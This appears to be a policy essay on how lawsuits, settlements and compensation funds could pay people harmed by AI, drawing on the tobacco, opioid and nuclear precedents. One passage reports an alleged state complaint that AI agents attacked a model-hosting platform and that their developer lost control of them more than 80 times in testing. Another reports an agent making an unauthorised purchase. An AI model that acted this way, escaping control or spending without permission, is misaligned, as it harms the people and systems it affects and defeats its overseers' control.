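In August 2026, Meta settled the states' claims that Facebook and Instagram harmed children. It agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion to 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, and Texas separately announced a settlement of more than $1 billion (JURIST, *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use*, 2026). About $12 billion of the main deal is guaranteed, and the rest depends on whether rivals accept similar limits (Bansal and Hendrix, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, 2026). Individuals and school districts can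 continue their own suits.

| Settlement | Amount for governments | Limits on spending | Examples of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco, 1998 | About $206 billion over 25 years | Few | 3.5% to tobacco control, 2000 to 2005 |
| Opioids, mostly since 2021 | More than $50 billion | At least 85% on the opioid crisis in the largest deal | Treatment and prevention, but also $61 million for law enforcement in 2024 |
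| Meta, 2026 | Up to $17.1 billion, plus Texas's share | Vary by state | Pennsylvania may use its share for "any lawful purpose"; part of Alaska's goes to its general fund |

Courts can also require defendants to pay for reducing the harm. In New Mexico's separate case against Meta, a jury imposed $375 million in penalties and a judge ordered another $567 million for a fund to reduce harm to young people, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). The fund makes up about 60% of the $942 million total.

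### Raising interests the parties ignored

Public bodies can also take part in other people's cases. In July 2025, a bipartisan group of states supported the class members who objected to the Clearview settlement. Bloomberg Law's *Clearview AI Biometric Deal Faces Renewed Pushback From States* (2025) reported their argument that the deal was inherently unfair because it did not stop the company from using class members' faces. At a minimum, they wanted everyone in the nationwide class to be able to opt out of that use. The appeals judges later rejected the deal for a different reason and did not think it had to ban that use. An opt-out would still have helped class members who never filed a claim and so would not have been paid.

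In the Character.AI bankruptcy, neither the company nor its creditors had much reason to protect children's chats, because the company wanted a high price for its assets and the creditors stood to share it. Two days after the filing, state attorneys general asked the judge to deal with minors' safety and privacy before any sale of the data, according to Law360's *AGs Say Character.AI Chats Must Be Protected In Ch. 11 Sale*. The Delaware Attorney General's *AG Jennings seeks consumer protections in Character.AI bankruptcy* (2026) also describes concerns about the company's safety practices. The company has since said that the buyer will not receive minors' accounts. The attorneys general may have influenced that decision, but privacy law and bad publicity also gave the company reasons to make it.

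### Payments to charities in place of victims

When dividing a settlement among class members would cost more than they would receive, a judge may allow the parties to give the money to charities whose work relates to the claims. Lawyers call this cy pres, from an old French phrase meaning "as near as possible".

Frank v. Gaos concerned Google's practice of passing people's search terms to the websites they clicked on. Google settled for $8.5 million. About $5.3 million was to go to six organisations for work on internet privacy, and more than $2 million to the class's lawyers. The class had about 129 million members, so dividing the $5.3 million equally would have given each about four cents. Ted Frank, a lawyer who campaigns against such settlements, objected. In 2019, the Supreme Court sent the case back to the lower courts to decide whether anyone had standing, without ruling on the practice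 of paying third parties instead of class members, known as cy pres. Justice Clarence Thomas dissented because the class members had given up their claims and received nothing.

Judge Richard Posner defended cy pres in Hughes v. Kore (2013), a case about small cash machine fees. He argued that paying a charity deters a company as much as paying its customers, and that the company would keep the money if neither were possible. Critics answer that deterrence does not compensate anyone, and that the company and the lawyers may choose charities for their own reasons. Google had already donated to some of the six organisations, and some of the class's lawyers had studied at universities among them.

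The Google case later supported the critics, when the parties agreed on a new $23 million settlement that paid people who filed claims an estimated $7.70 each. Paying everyone had seemed impossible, but so few people in a class that size file claims that the administrator could pay those who did. Members who did not file got nothing, whereas good privacy research might have helped them a little.

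### Qualified entities in Europe

The European Union's Representative Actions Directive (2020/1828) lets "qualified entities" sue for consumers. These are mostly consumer associations, but countries can also choose public bodies. To sue in another EU country, an entity must be non-profit and independent, and have publicly worked to protect consumers for at least a year. Courts there must accept its status.

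Under the EU's Representative Actions Directive, a qualified entity can ask a court to stop an unlawful practice without getting consumers' consent or proving loss. It can also seek refunds, repairs or compensation, which consumers can then collect without suing. The directive covers breaches of a list of EU laws that includes the data protection rules and the AI Act. It protects only people acting outside their trade or profession, so a court might well exclude job applicants rejected by hiring software.

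Whether a compensation claim covers a consumer also depends on where they live. Each country chooses between opt-in and opt-out for its own residents, but residents of other countries must always opt in. Suppose an AI companion app unlawfully charges a million Dutch users and a million Belgian users €20 each. A qualified entity sues in the Netherlands, which ordinarily uses opt-out for its own residents. If nobody opts out and 1% of the Belgians sign up, the claim covers €20 million of Dutch losses but only €200,000 of Belgian ones. A Belgian entity could join the action or sue at home, but it would need funding. Ireland's limits on outside funding are a particular problem because many American technology companies have their European headquarters there.

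### Harm without an individual claimant

California's suit against OpenAI concerns a danger to everyone who uses a connected computer. Attorney General Rob Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November 2026, alleges that hundreds of the company's experimental AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days that July. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Hugging Face could sue over its own losses. Other people can't claim damages merely because a future attack might reach them, but Bonta can ask a judge to order OpenAI to remove the danger.

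It is harder for public bodies to sue over damage to public information. In the invented town where fabricated videos confuse voters, an attorney general could sue where the voters could not, but would still need to identify a law the company had broken. Uthmeier cites an international study involving the BBC that found errors in about 45% of AI chatbots' answers about the news. He uses it as evidence that OpenAI misled customers about ChatGPT's reliability. His public nuisance claim refers to health, safety and peace, but not to accurate information.

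This choice is probably sensible. Consumer law applies easily to a company's false statement about its chatbot, but much less easily to the chatbot's false statement about an election. The First Amendment protects much false speech, and OpenAI will probably argue that it covers ChatGPT's answers. Courts have also resisted extending public nuisance law. In 2021, Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson because nuisance law did not cover the marketing of a lawful opioid.

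An attorney general who won such a case could obtain warnings, corrections or money for local journalism. These remedies would help the whole town, including voters who had never noticed the problem.

### People whom public bodies leave out

A state sues for its own residents. In November, Oregon became at least the tenth state to sue OpenAI over child safety (Campbell, 2026, *Oregon is the latest state to sue OpenAI over child safety*). About 15% of Americans live in those ten states. A teenager in Ohio could benefit if OpenAI changed ChatGPT nationwide, but Ohio would receive none of the money the suing states recovered. More states may sue, since 42 are investigating the company.

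People abroad depend on their own governments to sue for them. British Columbia sued OpenAI over a school shooting in the province, but Rohingya refugees could hardly have asked Myanmar's government to sue Meta for them while the country's army was driving them out.

Public bodies also choose which harms to pursue. Attorneys general of both parties have sued over children's safety. People harmed by biased hiring software have had less reliable support. In 2024, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces job discrimination law, filed a brief supporting Derek Mobley's suit against Workday. The next year, President Trump ordered agencies to give low priority to disparate impact cases, and the commission moved to close pending complaints based only on disparate impact. Private plaintiffs can still bring such claims, but they have to find their own lawyers and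 evidence.

A state attorney general has an even stronger reason not to sue when the state itself caused the harm. The Michigan attorney general's office defended the unemployment agency against workers whom MiDAS had wrongly accused of fraud.

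## Designing remedies for future AI harms

Public lawsuits can stop a harmful practice, but they seldom pay the people it hurt. Those people will still depend mainly on private lawsuits, settlements and funds, and somebody has to decide who qualifies. With AI, legislators can write many of the rules before the harm happens, when people don't yet know whether they will qualify, an advantage legislators lacked with asbestos.

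### The case for sharp lines

A sharp line is a rule that an administrator can apply with little judgment, such as a registration date or a list of ZIP codes. People just inside it get paid and people just outside it get nothing, however similar their losses. The defence of such rules rests on four claims:

1. Money and court time are limited, so nobody can examine every claim and pay every loss in full.
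2. When harm is diffuse, proving one person's share of it can cost more than the claim is worth.
3. A remedy therefore needs stand-ins for harm, meaning facts that are cheap to check and usually go with having suffered it.
4. Somebody has to fix the stand-ins in advance, so that claimants know whether they qualify and the defendant knows which claims its payment has ended.

If all of this is true, any workable line will exclude some harmed people, and their exclusion is the price of paying the others.

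Catastrophes are the best evidence that compensation money is limited. A 2025 proposal on Oxford Law Blogs would have frontier AI companies share liability because no single firm could pay for a large enough disaster, and it cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. In smaller cases, bargaining or politics often sets the limit, which can change, as it did when Congress stopped capping the 9/11 fund. Some funds also end with money left over, so a shortage cannot justify turning people away from them.

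Individual proof is burdensome partly because claimants have to supply it. The burden is smaller when whoever holds the records has to search them, as Australia's welfare agency did for the Robodebt refunds. Some burden remains because a hiring company's files may show that software rejected an applicant but not whether a fair program would have accepted her.

Eligibility criteria that stand in for harm can track wealth, nationality and language. The registration rule in the Bartz v. Anthropic book settlement excluded many foreign publishers that had no reason to deal with the US Copyright Office. Similarly, a fund for overcharged borrowers might accept only people who managed their loans through an English-language website. Suppose that, of 100,000 such borrowers, 70,000 used the website and 30,000, mostly recent immigrants, used a telephone line in their own language. If the rule admits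 56,000 of the website users (80%) and 4,000 of the telephone users (13%), whose loans a relative had put online, the administrator can truthfully report reaching 60% of the people harmed, but that figure hides the gap between the two groups.

Every inexpensive eligibility test relies on a stand-in for direct proof, so a gap between groups does not by itself show that a rule is unfair. But an administrator could thoroughly investigate a random sample of exposed people, compare the share of harmed people the rule admits in each group, and change the rule if the gap is unrelated to the harm. Legislators can also avoid some stand-ins by covering more causes of harm. New Zealand compensates people for accidental injuries regardless of cause, so a patient hurt by faulty medical software would not have to show that AI was involved. However, the scheme does not cover most illnesses or purely financial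 losses.

The claim that eligibility rules must be fixed in advance is the weakest. The Agent Orange settlement's cut-off did not give the manufacturers the finality they had paid for, because an appeals court let two excluded veterans sue. Congress also had to reopen the 9/11 fund for people who fell ill later. A defendant can have finality without permanent eligibility rules if it pays a fixed sum and the administrator is allowed to change later how the money is divided.

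People excluded by an eligibility rule also have little chance to point out its faults, as the owners of unregistered books found when they objected in Bartz. The arguments for sharp eligibility lines justify having them, but they offer little guidance on where to draw them and do not show that they should never move.

### Four ways to divide $500 million

Suppose a lending program scores 10 million people, and an error costs 100,000 of them $5,000 each in extra interest. The lender pays the total loss, $500 million, into a fund. The overcharged borrowers are hard to tell from the others, because each borrower saw only an interest rate.

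The administrator could require individual proof, which 10% of the harmed borrowers can supply. It could pay all 10 million borrowers the same amount. Or it could presume harm whenever a borrower's file has certain features, such as a score from the faulty version followed by an unusually high rate. Suppose 60% of the harmed borrowers and 49,500 others qualify this way. The administrator could also use this presumption but hold back a fifth of the money for later claims.

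| Rule | People paid | Payment each | Total to harmed people | Total to unharmed people | Left in the fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual proof | 10,000 | $5,000 | $50 million | $0 | $450 million |
| Equal payment | 10,000,000 | $50 | $5 million | $495 million | $0 |
| Presumption | 109,500 | $4,566 | $274 million | $226 million | $0 |
| Presumption with a reserve | 109,500 | $3,653 | $219 million | $181 million | $100 million |

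The presumption wrongly admits only one unharmed person in 200. But there are 99 unharmed borrowers for every harmed one, so unharmed people still make up 45% of those paid. This will happen with any diffuse harm that affects a small share of the people exposed, making an accurate presumption look wasteful.

Even so, harmed borrowers receive more than five times as much money under the presumption as under individual proof. That advantage would disappear if the presumption admitted 540,000 unharmed people, about 5.5% of all those unharmed. Each payment would then shrink to $833, and harmed borrowers would receive $50 million in all, the same as under individual proof.

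Requiring individual proof avoids mistaken payments but leaves 90,000 harmed people with nothing. If the unspent $450 million goes back to the lender, the lender pays for only a tenth of the damage it caused. Equal payment reaches every harmed person but covers only 1% of each person's loss, before administrative costs. If each payment cost about $31 to administer, the expected cost per work in the Anthropic settlement, paying 10 million people would use up $310 million and leave $19 for each.

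The reserve matters if some of the 40,000 harmed people whom the presumption missed have yet to discover their loss. It reduces each early claimant's payment by $913 and could pay 27,375 later claimants the same $3,653. If only 10,000 came forward, the administrator could divide the remaining $63 million among all claimants, adding about $531 to each payment. If 50,000 came forward, each would get $2,000, less than the early claimants but more than they would get without a reserve, which is nothing.

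### What current proposals would cover

Several recent proposals would make AI companies or governments pay for harm more readily than existing law does. Tran (2025) proposes a no-fault fund for AI products in regulatory sandboxes, where a regulator lets selected firms test products on real people with some legal requirements relaxed. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025), by Haykel of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, compares liability, immunity and no-fault payment for harm by AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision.

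The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) is a model bill for state legislatures from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced AI. The usual precedent for such laws is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which governs compensation for American nuclear accidents.

| Proposal or law | Who could claim | For what | Where | Until when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tran's sandbox fund | People harmed by AI products on trial in a sandbox | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
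| Haykel's pilot fund | People whose AI financial agent spent money without permission | Losses above a minimum | Not specified | Not specified |
| Future of Life Institute's bill | Anyone who suffers "catastrophic harm", alone or in a class | Harm that is part of a total of 100 deaths, 500 substantial injuries, more than $1 billion in property damage, or major disruption to infrastructure | Harm to a state resident or within the state, or a model available there | Six years from discovering the injury |
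| Price-Anderson Act | Members of the public harmed by a nuclear accident | Injury, illness, property damage and evacuees' living costs | The federal court where the accident happened | Three years from discovering the injury and its cause in the most serious accidents; otherwise, ordinary state deadlines |

### Funds that pay without fault

Tran argues that public money should compensate victims because a state that designs and supervises a sandbox helps create the risk. The legal exemptions firms receive there may also weaken victims' ordinary claims. Claimants would not have to prove negligence or a defect, but Tran does not specify whether they would have to prove that the AI system caused their injury. Tran also does not set payment amounts or say whether accepting payment would end the right to sue.

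Limiting the fund to sandboxes would create its own sharp cutoff. If a diagnostic tool missed one patient's cancer during the trial and another's a month after approval, only the first patient could claim from the fund, although the tool and the mistake were the same. One practical advantage of a sandbox is that a regulator can require firms, as a condition of entry, to keep a list of everyone they test the product on.

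Tran's 2026 paper on cross-border harm compares existing arrangements without proposing a specific institution. The comparison shows how much location would matter in an international fund. The Covax vaccine scheme paid people in conflict zones and in countries with weak courts. Nuclear treaties instead make the reactor's operator liable without fault and send claims to the courts of the country where the accident happened. The Paris Convention generally gives people ten years to claim for property damage, and many member countries now allow 30 years for personal injury.

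The Paris and Vienna Conventions on nuclear liability operated separately until the late 1980s. An accident in a Paris country did not automatically create liability for damage in a Vienna one, so a farmer's claim could depend on which treaty his government had signed. The amount available still varies by country. Belgium's cover for a major nuclear installation is €1.5 billion, including international funds, according to OECD Nuclear Energy Agency figures (2026), compared with more than $16 billion in the United States.

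Tran warns that compulsory insurance on the Paris model could shut out countries with little capital or weak insurance markets. The nuclear treaties also assume that the operator is a large, well-funded company. But the firm that deploys an AI system may be a start-up that adapted someone else's model, and making that firm solely liable could leave victims with a clear claim against a company that cannot pay.

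Haykel proposes starting with a narrow pilot, such as a fund for unauthorised purchases by AI financial agents. The administrator would check only that the loss happened and fell into a listed category. This check suits such losses because banks already record each transaction. Haykel worries that the safest developers would stay out of a voluntary scheme to avoid paying for riskier ones, and that developers would take less care once a shared fund covered their mistakes. One remedy is to let the fund recover money from the company responsible after paying the victim, as the American oil spill fund does.

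The minimum-loss requirement in Haykel's pilot would exclude much diffuse harm. In February 2025, OpenAI's Operator agent spent $31.43 of a journalist's money on eggs without permission. If agents did that to a million people and the fund had a $100 minimum, the victims would lose about $31 million in total and the fund would pay nothing. Adding up each person's losses over a year would help a little. It would be better to apply the minimum to the incident's total losses and credit every victim automatically.

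### Liability, immunity and the user's own fault

Haykel also considered making ordinary lawsuits easier. If an agent caused an injury by departing from published reliability methods or good industry practice, a court would presume that the developer was liable unless the developer showed otherwise. But few agreed standards exist.

State rules on shared fault could matter more than the presumption, and in effect they make eligibility depend on location. Haykel counts five American jurisdictions where a victim who is even 1% at fault recovers nothing. Suppose an agent wastes $5,000 after its user left it logged in to an account, and a jury finds the user half responsible. The user would recover nothing in Virginia, where any fault bars the claim, or in Georgia, where 50% fault does. The user would recover $2,500 in Texas, which bars only people who are mostly to blame, or in California, which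 only reduces the award.

Some legislators would rather give developers immunity in return for safety measures. California's SB 813, a 2025 bill, proposed a legal defence for companies that pass private safety audits, and the federal RISE Act would shield developers when licensed professionals such as doctors use their tools. Haykel suggests a narrower version in which customers who chose to use an AI product could not sue its certified developer, but bystanders could.

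Eligibility would then depend on a contract. If an AI agent emptied a couple's joint savings account, the husband who had signed up for the agent could not sue the developer, but his wife perhaps could. Haykel reasons that customers consented to the risk. Assuming consent is fair to a bank that tested the product and negotiated its price, but much less fair to someone who clicked through the terms of a free app.

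### A threshold for catastrophe

Under the Future of Life Institute's bill, the developer of a very large AI model would owe compensation for catastrophic harm even if it had been careful. The institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) gives the reason: "Victims can't prove what they can't see". Claimants could sue as a class, and the developer could not use its terms of service to force them into arbitration.

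Some parts of the bill suit diffuse harm unusually well. The 100 deaths can add up over 12 months and across all of one developer's models, so unconnected deaths in different states could count together. Read literally, the rules on place would also cover a victim abroad if people in the state could use the model, although courts would probably resist applying a state law so widely.

Under the bill's threshold, the families of 99 victims would have to prove negligence or a defect, but a 100th death would remove that requirement for all of them. A widow whose husband was the 40th victim could not use the bill until 60 more people had died and somebody had connected the deaths, while her six-year time limit would already be running. She would keep any claim she had under existing law. The Future of Life Institute's companion bill, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), would treat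 such models as products, but a product claim would require her to show a defect.

The catastrophe bill would not help the overcharged borrowers. Their $500 million loss is half the bill's threshold for property damage, and extra interest hardly counts as property damage. People harmed by freely downloadable models would also have less protection, because the developer would be liable only for foreseeable harm within five years of release. The bill contains no fund, reserve or insurance requirement, so victims could collect only from whatever assets the developers still had.

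Legislators can also use this kind of threshold to take claims away. An Illinois bill, SB 3444, defines "critical harms" to include death or serious injury to at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in property damage. It would protect developers from liability for these harms if the developers had published safety reports and had not acted intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI supported the bill, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026). If an accident killed 120 people, their families could win under the institute's bill without proving carelessness, but under the Illinois bill proving carelessness might not be enough.

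### The nuclear precedent

The Price-Anderson Act combines a limit on liability with a guaranteed source of money. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, each reactor site carries $500 million of private insurance. If damage exceeds that, owners contribute up to about $158 million for each of the 95 participating reactors, which adds about $15 billion. Congress decides what to do about damage beyond the limit.

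Payment could be slow. Owners need pay no more than $24.7 million per reactor per year, so the full contribution would take more than six years to arrive (Congressional Research Service, 2025). No accident has ever used up the insurance layer, so the shared pool is untested.

Under the Price-Anderson Act, nuclear operators can have to give up the defence that they were not at fault, but only in an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", a label that the regulator applies to the worst accidents. In those accidents, they also cannot rely on a limitation period if the victim sues within three years of discovering the injury and its cause. Until Congress removed the limit in 1988, victims also had to sue within 20 years of the accident. In other accidents, claimants generally have to prove negligence, as a federal appeals court confirmed in 2017 in a case brought by cancer patients.

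The regulator decided that the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania was not an extraordinary occurrence. Insurers still paid quickly for losses that were easy to see. They advanced living expenses to evacuated families, covered lost wages for more than 600 individuals and families, and later settled a class action over economic losses. The total, including legal costs, came to about $71 million.

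Roughly 2,000 people who blamed the radiation for their illnesses lost in court because they could not produce acceptable evidence that the accident had caused their tumours. The last of the litigation ended in 2003. Declaring the accident "extraordinary" would not have solved this problem, because that designation makes operators give up only arguments about fault and deadlines. Under the Future of Life Institute's bill, claimants would likewise not need to show that the developer was careless, but they would still have to show that the model caused the injury, which is usually the hardest thing to prove when harm is diffuse.

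### Records of who was exposed

A developer or its customer can record which version of a system was used on a person, when, and with what result. If such records let 55% of the overcharged borrowers prove their losses, harmed people would receive $275 million under individual proof, slightly more than under the presumption, and no one else would be paid. Good records could therefore remove much of the need for crude proxies for harm.

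Storing the records would cost little. At one kilobyte per person, records for the 10 million borrowers would take up 10 gigabytes, which fits on a phone. Privacy is a stronger objection, because a company could sell the list or lose it to hackers, and even the fact that someone used a mental health chatbot is sensitive. The law could require companies to keep only the date, version, result and a contact code, and have an independent body hold the key that links codes to names. Keeping full conversations would provide better evidence but put people's privacy at much greater risk.

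Existing proposals focus on records of developers' conduct. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and Sonsayar, 2025) draws on rules for nuclear power, aviation software and health care to propose that frontier developers document their safety measures, testing and governance. Those documents would help a court decide whether the developer took care, but they would not show whom the system affected. Developers of freely downloadable models usually cannot know that, so the duty to keep records of who was exposed would have to fall on the businesses that run the models.

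### Payment without a claim form

Requiring people to file claims can undo the effect of a generous eligibility rule. The Federal Trade Commission found a median claims rate of 9% in consumer settlements. At that rate, only 5,400 of the harmed borrowers who qualify under the presumption would be paid. If payments were capped at $5,000 each, they would share about $27 million, roughly half of what individual proof pays in the example. More people would probably file for $5,000 than for the small sums typical of those settlements, but probably not everyone would.

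Automatic payment works when a company's files show both the loss and a way to reach the person, as when a lender refunds extra interest to a borrower's account. A fund could pay recorded losses automatically and require claim forms only for harm that the files do not show. It would also need another way to pay people without bank accounts, who would otherwise be left out because they are poor.

The strongest objection to automatic payment is that it also sends money to unharmed people who would never have asked for it. After the Three Mile Island accident, adjusters asked evacuees to return any advance they had not spent, and people sent back several thousand dollars. This is slightly reassuring, but the amount was too small relative to the sums advanced to justify relying on people's honesty, and a fund would still need checks when payments are large.

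### Reserves and scheduled reviews

The Price-Anderson Act has the clearest rule on saving money for people who fall ill later. Once a court finds that claims may exceed the limit, no more than 15% of the money can be paid out without the court's approval. The plan for the rest must include amounts for injuries that may not appear until later, and must rank groups of claimants where necessary. The 15% cap keeps early claimants from emptying the fund while its size is in dispute.

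A reserve also lets the administrator correct the eligibility rule. Suppose the administrator of the $500 million fund reviews the presumption after two years and finds that it misses borrowers who used the telephone line. Changing the presumption admits 20,000 more harmed people and 5,000 unharmed ones. Paying each of them $3,653 costs about $91 million, which the reserve can cover. Without a reserve, the administrator would have to demand money back from people who had already spent it, or leave the mistake uncorrected.

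Reviews need set dates, or they tend to happen only after a campaign like the one that widened the 9/11 fund. Scheduled reviews can still be uneven, as they are under the Price-Anderson Act. The regulator must adjust reactor owners' contributions for inflation at least every five years, but its next required report to Congress on whether the law needs changing is due by the end of 2061, 40 years after the previous deadline.

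For AI, a review every two or three years would make more sense because products and records change so quickly. The reviewer should be able to tighten a rule as well as loosen it, for instance if the presumption admits far more unharmed people than expected. Defendants will object to the uncertainty, which is fair if a review could increase what they owe. The objection is much weaker if a review can only change how the administrator divides money the defendant has already paid.

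### Representing and hearing people outside the line

Present and future claimants have opposing interests in the size of the reserve. Since the Clearview settlement failed because of a similar conflict, American courts may well insist that each group have its own representative. None of the proposals for AI requires a lawyer for the future claimants. Such a lawyer might cost $500,000, or 0.1% of the example fund and less than $5 per admitted claimant.

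A representative for future claimants does not help people whom the rule excludes altogether, such as the owners of unregistered books. The parties could at least be required to estimate for the judge how many harmed people the definition leaves out, and to explain who they are and why they are excluded. Anthropic and the class lawyers could have made a rough estimate, since they knew how many files the company had taken and how few books were on the list. Such an estimate would take little work and give the judge a reason to ask questions.

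Under the Price-Anderson Act, when damage from a nuclear accident could exceed the liability limit, the regulator or any other "interested person" may give the court a plan for dividing the money, and the judge can adopt it, change it or write another. A legislature could copy this for AI settlements by letting excluded people propose a different eligibility rule and requiring the judge to answer in writing. The judge could reject a proposal that would cost too much, but could no longer dismiss one only because its author was outside the class.

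Hearing more people takes time, but the nuclear act's 15% rule offers a possible compromise. In the example, $75 million could be paid immediately, about $685 to each person the presumption admits, while the court considers whether to widen the presumption. The act also allows emergency payments without a release, so people could accept the money and still argue that they deserve more.
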